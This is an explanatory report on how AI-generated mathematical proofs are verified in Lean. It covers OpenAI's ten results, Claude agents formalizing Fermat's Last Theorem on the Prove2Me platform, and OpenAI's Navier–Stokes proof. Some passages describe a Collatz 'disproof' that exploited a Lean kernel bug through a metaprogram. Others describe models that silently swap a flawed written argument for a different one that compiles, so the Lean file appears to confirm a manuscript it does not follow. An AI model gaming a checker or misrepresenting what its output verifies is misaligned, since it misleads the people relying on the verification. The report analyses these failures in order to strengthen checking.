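| 4. Connes's conjecture | 1 | only one assessment |
| 5. Computing the permanent of a matrix | 3 | credit for older methods |
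| 6. Repeated quantum games | 1 | none after the objection was withdrawn |
| 7. Closest vector problem | 2 | some calculations are abbreviated |
| 8. Ehrhart's volume conjecture | 2 | important steps are too compressed to check |
| 9. Multicolor Ramsey numbers | 1 | only one assessment |
| 10. Two conjectures about graphs | 2 | one calculation is missing |

The review ended with no confirmed error in a main result. The most serious objection, raised in an early assessment, was that a condition in chapter 6 looked reversed. The manuscript required the average probability of failure to exceed a certain number, and it marked failure with a bar over a letter. The software used to extract text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the formula seemed to refer to success. The objection was sound for the altered formula, and the reviewers withdrew it after looking at the original page.

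The objection to chapter 8 stands. One reviewer asked for minor revisions, and the other asked for major ones because the chapter moves too quickly through several difficult steps in analysis. Neither found a false claim. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the chapter as "verification incomplete". The Lean proof is good evidence for the theorem if the Lean statement is right, but it doesn't fill gaps in the manuscript. A formal proof can even follow a different argument from the manuscript's. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that this happened with OpenAI's later Navier–Stokes proof.

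Kallel and El Louadi recommend that future releases name the people who read the formal statements, give their qualifications and the hours they spent, and list every definition that does not come from a library. They propose four levels of assurance and place the August results at the second level, because the statements are available separately and a kernel has checked the proofs. To reach the third, a named expert would have to vouch for each statement.

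### Later corrections and acceptance

Specialists have begun to build on several of the results. The strongest direct support that Sienicki and Sienicki found is for chapter 7, which shows that the closest vector problem is hard to solve even approximately. OpenAI's theorem covers approximations within a factor of n^(1/400), where n measures the size of the problem. A later paper by Song raises this factor to almost n^(1/8). When n is one million, the two factors are about 1.04 and 5.6. If Song's proof is correct and both papers define the problem in the same way, OpenAI's weaker result follows from it.

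Other papers provide different kinds of support. Fournier-Facio, and separately Kun and Thom, used the method from chapter 3 to construct more non-sofic groups, which required them to study how it works. Liu determined when Ehrhart's bound is exact, but this result does not confirm OpenAI's proof of the bound.

Some experts have relied on the Lean proofs, at least at first. Henry Yuen proved a weaker version of the chapter 6 theorem in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumes the new proof is correct because a Lean version supposedly exists, but adds that he needs time to digest the argument.

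The main correction so far concerns credit. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* quotes mathematician Stephen Miller as saying that OpenAI effectively plagiarized his work. The sphere-packing proof depends on an argument that he and a collaborator published in 2016. The key step for the non-sofic group combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI had claimed that none of the ten problems had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade. It later changed that wording and promised small updates to the manuscript. Lean could not have caught this, because a formal proof does not record who had an idea first.

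When a verdict depends on people reading a written proof, it may have to be reassessed, as happened in an earlier episode. In February 2026, OpenAI tried its models on First Proof, a set of ten research problems. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that experts reviewed the model's answers and that the work took one week. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI called the week a "chaotic sprint" and admitted that the method was far from ideal. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, OpenAI first considered one of the attempts likely to be correct, then reassessed it after criticism from experts and the wider community.

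In October 2026, OpenAI released a much larger set of 722 manuscripts, only some of which had Lean proofs. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that OpenAI later corrected or withdrew some papers. Zvi counts three withdrawals in *New Math from OpenAI*, all of manuscripts without Lean proofs. Three cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and a wrong formal statement might take longer to notice than a wrong written proof.

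## The 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Anyone who wants to judge the formal statements of OpenAI's ten results has to read 218 new definitions, but the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem requires no new definitions. It says that if n is greater than 2, no positive integers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. The proof is much more complicated. Andrew Wiles announced one in 1993, and two months into the checking a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles spent a year repairing it, partly with Richard Taylor. The version he published in 1995 is 129 pages long and relies on decades of earlier research.

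In August 2026, agents running Anthropic's AI model Claude formalized a version of this proof in Lean in eleven days. Anthropic announced the result on 4 September and called it the largest Lean proof ever constructed. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had been leading a project to formalize the same theorem since 2024. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he congratulates Anthropic and notes that this was the last theorem left on Freek Wiedijk's list of 100 challenges for proof assistants.

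Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a companion document with a timeline and excerpts from Claude's reasoning, reports that the proof uses 29,511 theorems, whose proof files contain about 533,000 smaller lemmas. Together they come to about 13 million lines, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate, not counting Mathlib. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities, but wrote no other Lean and no mathematics.

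The agents produced about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each theorem in the final proof. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* puts the cost of these tokens at $300,000, using the list price of Claude Fable 5.1. This figure excludes input tokens and is only illustrative, because Anthropic used an internal model that it describes as roughly comparable.

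### From a counterexample to a contradiction

It is enough to prove the theorem when the exponent is 4 or an odd prime p, because every exponent above 2 is a multiple of one of these. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ. The Frey curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), is an elliptic curve, which means you can add two of its points to get a third. The proof shows that this curve would have properties that no curve can have.

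Some points on the curve give zero when p copies of them are added. These points form a p-by-p grid, and the symmetries of the algebraic numbers rearrange them. Number theorists call this rearrangement the mod p representation of the curve. The proof connects it to modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions. Each has a level, a whole number that describes its symmetry.

| Part of the proof | What it contributes | Finished |
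|---|---|---|
| Mazur's theorem | the mod p representation is irreducible, so it cannot be broken into smaller parts | day 5 |
| Langlands–Tunnell theorem | the mod 3 representation, if irreducible, comes from a modular form | day 11, morning |
| Switch from 3 to 5 | another way in when the mod 3 representation is not suitable | day 2 |
| Modularity lifting | the Frey curve itself comes from a modular form | day 11, 10 pm |
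| Ribet's theorem | the mod p representation comes from a form of level 2 | day 11, 10 pm |

There are no modular forms of the required kind at level 2, so the supposed solution cannot exist. According to Buzzard's post, the agents developed enough of Mazur's work to handle primes from 17 upwards. An earlier Lean project, flt-regular, had proved Fermat's theorem for a class of exponents called regular primes, and the smallest odd prime outside that class is 37.

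The agents followed a 1995 exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor. Buzzard's project takes a more modern route, which Taylor planned almost entirely, according to Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*. The project has funding until September 2029. The *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint* explains that by then the project should have reduced the theorem to results known by the end of the 1980s, including Mazur's, which it assumes for now. The Claude agents had to prove everything not already in Mathlib.

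### How Prove2Me divides the work

The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. About 7% of the non-boilerplate lines in the final proof still came from these attempts. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved the project to Prove2Me, a platform from a Columbia University group led by Tianyi Peng, who also works at Anthropic and started the Fermat project.

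*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which each theorem has its own card, with a formal statement that ends in `sorry` and a description in ordinary language that other agents can search. Nobody can edit the statement after publication. A proof is a separate file containing a theorem called `solution`, whose type must match the statement exactly. This file may import other cards, including ones not yet proved.

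For example, one card might contain this statement:

```lean
theorem even_product (n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by sorry
```

Another might state that 2 divides n² + n. An agent can prove the second statement from the first:

```lean
theorem solution (n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ n ^ 2 + n := by
  have h : n ^ 2 + n = n * (n + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact even_product n
```

The first card is then a child of the second. Lean can check this file while `even_product` is still open, because the check requires only the child's statement. Another agent can work on `even_product` without downloading the parent. Once that agent proves it, the platform marks both theorems as proved.

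This also saves a lot of computing. In an ordinary Lean project, changing a proof forces Lean to recompile every file that depends on it, even if the statement stays the same. Chen and colleagues identify this as the main bottleneck in earlier projects with many agents. On Prove2Me, a new proof doesn't require Lean to recompile any other file.

Anthropic credits the platform with turning failure into success, but its account includes no controlled comparison. Chen and colleagues say they cannot separate the platform's effect from that of stronger models in their own, smaller projects, the largest of which came to 151,000 lines.

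In the Fermat run, modularity lifting and Ribet's theorem both stayed open until the last evening, though agents had finished many of their parts earlier. At about 10 pm on 17 August, the platform accepted a proof of the last open statement. Its parent then had no open children, so it closed too, as did each statement above it, up to Fermat's Last Theorem, within a minute.

### Why separate checks are enough

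Suppose that every theorem has a Lean file that proves it from Mathlib and the statements of its children, and that following children from any theorem never leads back to an earlier one. Since there are finitely many theorems, every such path must end at a theorem without children. We can put that theorem first in a list, cross it out wherever it appears as a child, and repeat, adding each new theorem to the end. In the resulting list, every theorem comes after its children.

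The first theorem in the list has no children, so its file proves it outright. Take any later theorem and assume that everything before it has a complete proof. Its children are all among those earlier theorems, so their proofs can replace the `sorry` placeholders. The theorem's own file needs no changes, because Lean doesn't use the proofs of cited theorems when it checks a file. By induction, every theorem in the list has a complete proof, including the last one.

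The replacement works only if the statements match exactly. If a parent uses a child "for every n" but the child's proof covers only n > 0, the case n = 0 is missing. The two files must also use the same definitions and the same version of Mathlib. Prove2Me therefore checks a proof in the same environment as its statement and forbids later edits.

The other requirement is that there be no cycles. These two files violate it:

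```lean
-- file 1 imports the statement of two_eq_one
theorem one_eq_two : 1 = 2 := two_eq_one.symm

-- file 2 imports the statement of one_eq_two
theorem two_eq_one : 2 = 1 := one_eq_two.symm
```

Each file contains a valid deduction, since reversing an equation is always allowed, and neither contains a `sorry` of its own. But each theorem depends on the other, so neither can come first in the list, and together they prove nothing. A program that only checked that every theorem had an accepted file would accept both. A program that starts from theorems without children and works upwards would leave both open.

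Agents can create a cycle by accident when two statements are equivalent, because one agent may derive the first from the second while another derives the second from the first. Anthropic describes the platform's graph of theorems as acyclic, but outside checkers have to confirm this themselves.

### From "proved" on the platform to one Lean theorem

About 25 minutes after the final theorem closed, a team member asked in the project chat whether all of Fermat's Last Theorem was now formalized. Claude replied that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". Lean had checked about 30,000 files against placeholders, and nobody had yet put them together.

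The team did the remaining checks in this order:

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 18 August: recompile all 29,511 theorems from source, outside the platform | the result no longer depends on the platform's records |
| 19 August: build everything as a single Lean project | real proofs replace the placeholders, and the final theorem uses exactly the three standard axioms |
| In the same build: derive Mathlib's own statement of the theorem | the result implies a version that the team did not write |
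| `comparator`, on the released files | the statement matches a reference file that imports only Mathlib, and Lean's kernel accepts the whole proof again from scratch |
| nanoda, on the released files | a separately written kernel accepts every declaration |

The single build rules out circular dependencies, because Lean does not allow a file to import another file that depends on it. Building everything together is harder than compiling the files separately. For instance, two files can each contain a helper lemma with the same name, but Lean rejects the repeated name when it loads them together. On the last night of the run, Claude estimated that removing duplicates to get a single build would take about a week. The team had a working build two days later, with many of the duplicates still in place.

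nanoda ran with two small patches to make it faster. Anthropic published them and says that they leave the typing rules unchanged. They are still worth reading, since one of the bugs found in Lean's kernel in August came from the way it stored earlier results to avoid repeating work.

Buzzard then built the project himself and ran the standard checking tool on it. He also considered whether the agents might have exploited a bug in Lean, a reasonable concern so soon after the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture and another August bug that had affected both Lean's kernel and nanoda. The Next Web reports that he asked an agent to list every line that was not part of a definition or a proof. He read the roughly 100 lines it returned, which defined a tactic for convenience.

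Such a search should find a metaprogram like the one behind the Collatz exploit. But Buzzard relied on an agent to find it and did not read the other 13 million lines. He concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely, partly because the code clearly develops the mathematics that the proof needs.

### False statements caught during the run

Agents wrote all the intermediate statements, and some of these were false. Unless the kernel has a bug, it will reject any proof of a false statement, so a false statement cannot affect the final theorem. But it can waste a lot of work, because an agent may derive an important theorem from a child statement that nobody can prove. Other agents therefore usually checked each new statement before anyone worked on it.

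Reviewers sometimes missed mistakes. On day 11, Claude reported that a lemma it had approved in review was false. Before anyone had tried to prove the lemma, another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that Claude had argued about only in general terms.

That evening, about an hour and a half before the run ended, another agent objected to a different lemma that Claude had passed. The lemma concerned two maps, F and G. Its hypothesis was that rF(x) = rG(x) for some number r and every x, and its conclusion was that F and G were equal.

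Angles give a simpler example of the mistake. Let F leave every angle unchanged and let G add 180°. F and G are different, but doubling their values for an angle x gives 2x and 2x + 360°, which are the same angle. Concluding that F and G are equal because their doubles are equal would be valid if both maps respected addition, but G does not, since it sends 0° to 180°. The lemma lacked the corresponding condition.

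Claude had argued that multiplication by r can be cancelled because it reaches every point. That reasoning works when the multiplication comes before F and G, but in this lemma it came afterwards. Claude reworked the argument, found both errors and decided to post a correction.

Nobody can edit a card, so agents correct one by publishing a new statement and deriving the parent from that instead. On day 9, an agent found a false statement at 10:10 am, and by 12:54 pm the agents had corrected it and proved the whole branch that depended on it. Chen and colleagues describe a similar case in an earlier project. An agent used a lemma that lacked a boundary condition, a second agent disproved the lemma, and the first agent published a corrected version that completed the branch.

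Claude chose most of the published excerpts, and Anthropic did not independently verify the mathematics in them. The excerpts show that the agents caught some mistakes in time, but not how many false statements the agents wrote or how much extra work those statements caused.

### Why a restricted "Ribet" is enough

The theorems that the agents called "Mazur", "Ribet" and "Langlands–Tunnell" are weaker than the theorems usually known by those names. The agents proved only the cases the argument needs, and they defined some concepts narrowly. In their version, for example, whether a curve is modular depends on the equation chosen to describe it.

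This cannot weaken the final theorem. The last part of the argument has roughly this form:

```lean
theorem final (Counterexample Modular : Prop)
    (h1 : Counterexample → Modular) (h2 : ¬ Modular) :
    ¬ Counterexample :=
  fun c => h2 (h1 c)
```

The proof is valid under any definition of `Modular`, even one no textbook would use, as long as the kernel accepts both `h1` and `h2`. If the agents had defined the word so that no curve was modular, `h2` would have been easy to prove, but they could not have proved `h1` without already knowing that there was no counterexample. If they had made every curve modular, `h1` would have been easy to prove and `h2` impossible.

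The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem mentions only whole numbers, so an auditor who trusts the checks can ignore every definition the agents introduced. Definitions matter more when they appear in the theorem's statement, as in OpenAI's disproof of Connes's conjecture.

These limits matter to anyone who wants to use Ribet's theorem for another purpose. The project's documentation, as Claude quotes it, warns that none of these results "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem".

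It can also take some work to find out which argument the agents formalized, because the kernel accepts any valid one. About five hours after the agents finished the part based on Mazur's work, a remark by a human reviewer led Claude to read back through the statements. Claude concluded that the proof followed an argument Mazur published in 1977 about points of finite order. It had the impression that people usually cite a different argument, from 1978, for this step.

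### What the length did to the code

About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare the proof with Buzzard's project and to say what might keep it out of Mathlib. All the figures in this table come from Claude's own assessment:

| Measure | Claude's figure |
|---|---|
| Lean files | 60,474 |
| Time for a complete build | 5 hours 52 minutes, on 96 cores with 512 GiB of memory |
| Theorem statements in proof files that repeat one in another proof file | about two in five |
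| Lines in proof files copied word for word from elsewhere in the project | about a fifth |
| Share of the code, in bytes, that consists of generated preambles | 31% |
| Files that set their own computation limits | about 11,700 |
| Proof files changed by one upgrade of Lean and Mathlib | 7,620 of 29,511 (26%) |

The build takes about 563 core-hours, roughly a thousandth of what the kernel-only proof about 3×3 matrices needed. A university department could afford to rent a suitable machine for six hours, but the build needs 512 GiB of memory, which is more than an ordinary computer has.

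Buzzard counted 13.4 million lines in the project and found that it took nearly twenty times as long to compile as Mathlib. It has only five or six times as many lines, so Lean spends three or four times as long per line. Higher computation limits may be part of the reason. Lean normally stops when a proof takes too much work, which it measures in units called heartbeats. The project's default limit is 20 times Lean's, and some files raise it to 2,000 times Lean's or remove it. Mathlib overrides the limit in only five places, each for a single declaration. A high limit lets agents leave slow proofs as they are, but it does not make those proofs less certain.

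The duplication comes from how the agents divided the work. An agent can import another card, but not a helper lemma inside that card's proof file, so an agent that needs the lemma has to copy it or write it again. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The kernel checks every copy, so the copies don't affect the theorem's correctness, but they make the project longer, and anyone who wants to improve such a lemma has to change it hundreds of times.

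The preambles keep changes in other files from breaking a proof. The tactic `simp`, for example, uses every simplification rule that the imported files make available. If another file adds a rule, `simp` may simplify a goal differently, and the next line of the proof may then fail. The preambles switch off such rules so that each proof runs under the same conditions in the full project as it did alone.

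They offer less protection when Lean itself changes. Moving the project from Lean 4.30 to Lean 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, changed 26% of the proof files, and 5,672 of them (19%) needed individual repairs. The scripts break, but an independent checker can still replay proof objects exported from the old version. People who want to use the results alongside current mathematics need scripts that still compile, so someone has to repair them after each major upgrade.

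### Why Mathlib would not take it

Mathlib's maintainers want general theorems that other people can build on, so a version of Ribet's theorem that is useful only for proving Fermat's Last Theorem would be of little use to them. The code would also fail most of the library's mechanical rules. Over 900 of its files are longer than Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines, which only two of Mathlib's own files exceed. Many lemmas have names that mean nothing to a reader. Anthropic removed the agents' comments before publication because they mixed mathematics with project management.

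Even well-written code would have to wait for a reviewer. Mathlib had more than 2,600 open proposals for changes in mid-2026, according to its contribution page, as cited by Claude. By September there were around 3,000, according to The Next Web, with more than 600 active in the review queue. Buzzard, one of the maintainers, says the library does not currently accept reviews by AI systems. Its reviewers are also reluctant to spend time on AI-generated code, because most of what they receive is poor.

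Mathlib's rules require contributors to say when they have used a language model and to understand everything it wrote. Nobody can meet the second requirement for this proof. Someone who read 1,000 lines an hour for eight hours a day would need about 1,300 working days to read the 10.5 million lines that are not boilerplate.

Claude suggests that people could instead develop parts of the project for Mathlib themselves, using the existing files as a reference. The agents had to formalize many objects that Mathlib lacked, including modular curves and their Jacobians, which number theorists use well beyond Fermat's theorem. Some of the work on deformation rings originally came from Buzzard's project.

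### Buzzard's view

Buzzard thinks mathematicians learn essentially nothing about Fermat's Last Theorem from the formal proof. In a blog passage quoted in a thread started by jlebar (2026), he says that he was already 99.9% sure of the proof and that most number theorists were 100% sure. As far as he can tell, the formalization "just faithfully follows the early literature on the proof and adds nothing".

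He is much more impressed by what the proof shows about formalization. Anthropic quotes him as calling it an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement" and a big step towards automatically formalizing the modern mathematical literature. He expects such methods to uncover errors in published work, reduce the load on referees and make proofs written by language models easier to check. He concludes that machine-made formal results are now robust enough to build on, because this proof has many layers, each of which depends on earlier ones.

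The case for checking new proofs is less direct. The Claude agents knew that the theorem was true, and they could follow a detailed exposition that experts had studied for thirty years, so any false statement was almost certainly a mistake in their translation. A new proof by an AI system might itself be wrong, and agents could spend weeks on a step that nobody can repair.

Cost may become less of an obstacle. In a smaller experiment, Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions to Claude to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The Claude agents worked through Prove2Me and finished in three days.

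Buzzard's project continues. He had promised his funder to reduce Fermat's theorem to results from the 1980s, and the Claude proof goes much further than that. But he had also promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to create an interactive document that lets people explore the modern proof. He doubts that Anthropic will create such a document. Others have begun to make the older argument easier to follow, and one participant in the thread linked to a tutorial on it, saying that agents would struggle to write such a text without a proof outline.

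## The Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version

On 8 September 2026, four days after Anthropic announced its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, OpenAI published a proof of a previously unproved result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It published the proof both as a 166-page manuscript and in Lean. The equations are the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

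According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the work began on 1 September, and about 88 hours later a group of roughly 10,000 agents running an unreleased model had a proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and check it. By comparison, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about eleven years. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the Navier–Stokes computation cost $6–10 million. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the Millennium Prize.

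A rumor prompted the effort. OpenAI later traced the rumor to Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had used AI tools to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI says it did not see their work before they published it. Buckmaster told NPR he believes the company knew more about their approach than it has admitted.

### What the theorem states

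The Clay problem asks for a proof of any one of four statements:

| Statement | Space | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | infinite | none | every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever |
| B | periodic | none | the same |
| C | infinite | allowed, if smooth | for some starting flow and force, no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever |
| D | periodic | allowed, if smooth | for some starting flow and force, no smooth solution lasts forever |

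OpenAI claims C and D. Neither contradicts A or B, which concern fluids with no external force. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed in a 79-page paper that such a fluid can also break down. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reports that their proof depends on a numerical certificate they have not yet released.

OpenAI's manuscript *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves C by describing a particular flow. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force acts on it within a bounded region. A vortex forms and narrows, and its top speed grows without limit as time approaches 1.

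The energy stays bounded because the fast region, or core, shrinks. If τ is the time remaining, the core's radius is proportional to τ^(1/2), its height to τ^(1/2−h) and its speed to τ^(−1/2−h), where h is a fixed number below 1/100. The core's volume is therefore proportional to τ^(3/2−h). Its energy is proportional to the volume times the square of the speed, which is τ^(1/2−3h), and so shrinks to zero as τ does. With h = 0.005, for example, as τ falls from 1 to one millionth, the speed increases by a factor of about 1,070 and the core's energy falls to about 0.12% of its original value.

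The description of the Lean files, OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, states the result in the form that the Clay problem asks for. In outline, and with invented names, the theorem for infinite space looks like this:

```lean
theorem breakdown (ν : ℝ) (hν : 0 < ν) :
    ∃ u₀ f, Admissible u₀ f ∧
      ¬ ∃ u p, SmoothForever u p ∧ BoundedEnergy u ∧
        Solves ν u₀ f u p
```

Here ν is the viscosity, u₀ the starting flow, f the force, u the velocity and p the pressure. Neither the vortex nor a fluid at rest appears in this form. Besides showing that the constructed solution breaks down, the proof has to show that any smooth solution with bounded energy agrees with it until time 1. Otherwise, another solution might exist for the same force and last forever.

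As with OpenAI's ten earlier results, an auditor has to read the definitions behind these names, especially the definition of an admissible force. For any smooth swirling flow w confined to a bounded region, a fluid whose velocity at time t is t/(1−t) times w satisfies the Navier–Stokes equations if one defines the force as whatever makes the two sides equal. The velocity and the force both become infinite at time 1, so if `Admissible` required the force to be smooth only before then, the theorem would be trivial. Most of the manuscript deals with keeping the force smooth at time 1.

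Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the Lean code compiled and that mathematicians seem to agree the proof is correct. The project uses Lean 4.34.0-rc2, which is newer than the versions with July's kernel bugs, and includes instructions for running `comparator`. Scientific American wrote that certifying the proof in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". That is reasonable for the theorem, but it doesn't mean that every line of the manuscript is correct.

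### A wrong proof that becomes a correct one

In October, *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argued that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The paper points out that people use "autoformalization" to mean either finding some Lean proof of a theorem, with a written proof as a guide, or translating the written text itself, including its definitions, lemmas and reasoning. A kernel can confirm that someone has found a proof, but not that a translation is faithful.

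Their simplest example is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The claim is true, but they wrote a proof that relies on a wrong factorization, (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, while the polynomial equals 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The model returned a correct proof with the right factors, which could look like this:

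```lean
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

A faithful translation would have contained `(x - 1) * (x + 1)^2` in the third line, and Lean would have rejected it. Someone who knew only that the written proof had "a Lean version that compiles" would wrongly conclude that the written proof was sound.

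A model can also change a correct proof when writing it in Lean. In another test, the written proof that the trace of A² is never negative for a symmetric matrix A began by changing to a basis in which A is diagonal. The model's Lean proof skipped this step and showed directly that the trace is the sum of the squares of A's entries.

Bastounis and colleagues attribute such changes to how models usually work. A model writes a Lean proof, then repeatedly runs Lean and revises the proof until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this loop compares the result with the original text. If the written argument is wrong, the loop can end only when the model departs from it.

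### Lemma 8.6 and the extra derivative

The first mismatch they describe in the Navier–Stokes proof is in Lemma 8.6, one of the many corrections that keep the force smooth. At this point the construction uses two extra variables, y₁ and y₂, each of which runs around a circle. Given a smooth function F with average zero, the lemma solves the equation Nφ = F, where N is the derivative in a fixed direction:

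N = (√2 − 1)∂/∂y₁ + ∂/∂y₂

One can write F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂). Applying N multiplies wave k by 2πi·d, where d = (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. To find φ, one divides each wave by this factor. Because √2 is irrational, d is never zero unless k₁ and k₂ both are, but it can be small:

| k | d | Size of k, written \|k\| |
|---|---|---|
| (5, −2) | 0.0711 | 5.4 |
| (12, −5) | −0.0294 | 13 |
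| (29, −12) | 0.0122 | 31.4 |

Dividing by d enlarges these waves by at most a constant times |k|, about as much as taking one derivative. To see this, multiply d = k₁√2 + (k₂ − k₁) by −k₁√2 + (k₂ − k₁). The product is (k₂ − k₁)² − 2k₁², which is a nonzero integer, so its absolute value is at least 1. The absolute value of the second factor is at most a constant times |k|, so |d| is at least a constant divided by |k|.

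The lemma bounds φ and its derivatives up to order m in terms of the derivatives of F. Taking m derivatives multiplies wave k by at most a constant times |k|^m, and dividing by d contributes another factor of |k|. If the derivatives of F up to order r are bounded, the strength of wave k in F is at most a constant divided by |k|^r. Adding up all the waves gives a sum of |k|^(m+1−r) terms.

This sum has to be finite. The number of pairs k with size near s is proportional to s, so summing 1/|k|³ over all pairs is like summing s/s³ = 1/s² over all positive whole numbers s, which is finite. With 1/|k|², the terms would be 1/s and the sum would be infinite. OpenAI takes r = m + 4 in the manuscript, which gives 1/|k|³.

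The Lean proof takes r = m + 5 because it uses a general lemma about waves that requires four more derivatives than the order it controls. Division by d makes that order m + 1 here, so the lemma requires m + 5 derivatives. The resulting sum has a fourth power in the denominator instead of a third. Bastounis and colleagues found the same m + 5 in several related Lean theorems.

The Lean bound is weaker because it uses five derivatives instead of four. For the wave k = (29, −12), the largest fifth derivative is about 182 times the largest fourth derivative, so the Lean bound allows φ to be about 182 times larger, apart from the constants. Someone who needs the four-derivative bound cannot cite the Lean theorem for it.

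But the calculation above proves the written bound. The difference also seems harmless for the rest of the argument. F is smooth, so all its derivatives exist, and the manuscript's later estimates appear to require only that the number of extra derivatives is fixed.

### A different way to bound the pressure

The other mismatch is in the proof that two solutions with the same force must agree. Let w be the difference between their velocities and π the difference between their pressures. To show that w is zero, the proof bounds the effect of π near the edge of a large ball of radius R.

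In the manuscript, this bound depends on B, which measures the size of w inside the ball. The Lean version also depends on A, which measures how fast w varies from place to place:

| | Manuscript | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| First part of the bound | (B + 1)·B^(1/2)/R | (B^(1/2) + 1)·(A/R + 1/R²) |
| Second part | B^(3/4)/R^(7/4) | B^(3/4)/R^(7/4) |
| Key fact about the pressure | cited from the literature | proved in Lean, in a simpler case |

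Both versions multiply the whole bound by a constant. The first parts differ because the manuscript cites a theorem about Riesz transforms, operations that recover the pressure from the velocity, while the Lean proof uses only an easier case of that theorem, which follows directly from Fourier analysis. Reaching that case takes an extra derivative of w, which introduces A. An agent that must prove anything missing from Mathlib has good reason to use the easier case.

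Bastounis and colleagues describe their comparison of the two versions as delicate and very time-consuming. But when they asked GPT-6 Astra about each of these passages, it described the mismatch in just over three minutes. This suggests that models could compare a manuscript with its Lean version lemma by lemma. People would still have to check the reported mismatches, and they could not be sure that the models had found them all.

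### What the mismatches change

Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the manuscript is correct. They also accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true. If the formal statement matches the Clay problem and the kernel's check is sound, C and D hold even if the manuscript contains mistakes. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen believes the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

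OpenAI's description of the repository is compatible with that. It says the files formalize the "results presented in" the manuscripts, which does not necessarily mean that they follow the same arguments. Readers could easily assume that they do, since OpenAI published the two versions together.

It is less clear how much the Lean proof supports the manuscript. Bastounis and colleagues write that a formal version may offer no confidence in the written argument. They are right about the cubic, where the model replaced the one step that mattered. In the Navier–Stokes proof, both mismatched passages have close counterparts in Lean that serve the same purpose in the larger argument. This is some evidence that the manuscript's strategy works, though it does not confirm any particular line. Two examples are also too few to show how much of the manuscript the Lean proof follows.

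The company published a similar pair of documents about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Bastounis and colleagues think these very probably contain substantial mismatches too, but they have made only a preliminary examination.

### Ambiguity at every level of a hierarchy

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of translation. Suppose a textbook gives a polynomial p and defines n* as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then defines r = 1/(n* + 1) and includes the identity (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The identity is trivial, but it makes sense only if n* exists.

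If p is x₁² + x₂² − n, then n* is the smallest number that is not a sum of two squares. Since 0, 1 and 2 are such sums and 3 is not, n* = 3 and r = 1/4. But if p is x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so n* does not exist. A careless translation can hide this, because Mathlib's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 for the empty set. This gives r = 1, and Lean accepts the identity.

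No program can decide for every polynomial whether n* exists. No program can solve the halting problem either, which is to decide whether any given program ever stops. Deciding whether n* exists is harder, because it means determining whether there is some n for which an endless search through all possible solutions fails. Even a machine that could solve the halting problem could not always do this.

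Logicians rank such questions by how often "there is" and "for all" alternate in them. The halting problem is at level 1 of this hierarchy, and the existence of n* is at level 2. Bastounis and colleagues show that, for every level from 2 upwards, there are similar definitions for which deciding whether the number exists is as hard as any question at that level. A translator that always gives either a faithful translation or a correct report that none exists would have to answer all of these questions, so its task would lie beyond every level of the hierarchy.

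### What the theorem shows about real papers

The theorem concerns a translator that must respond correctly to every possible text, so it does not show that any particular paper is impossible to translate. Similarly, no program can decide in every case whether one equational law implies another, yet the Equational Theories Project settled all 22 million cases it considered.

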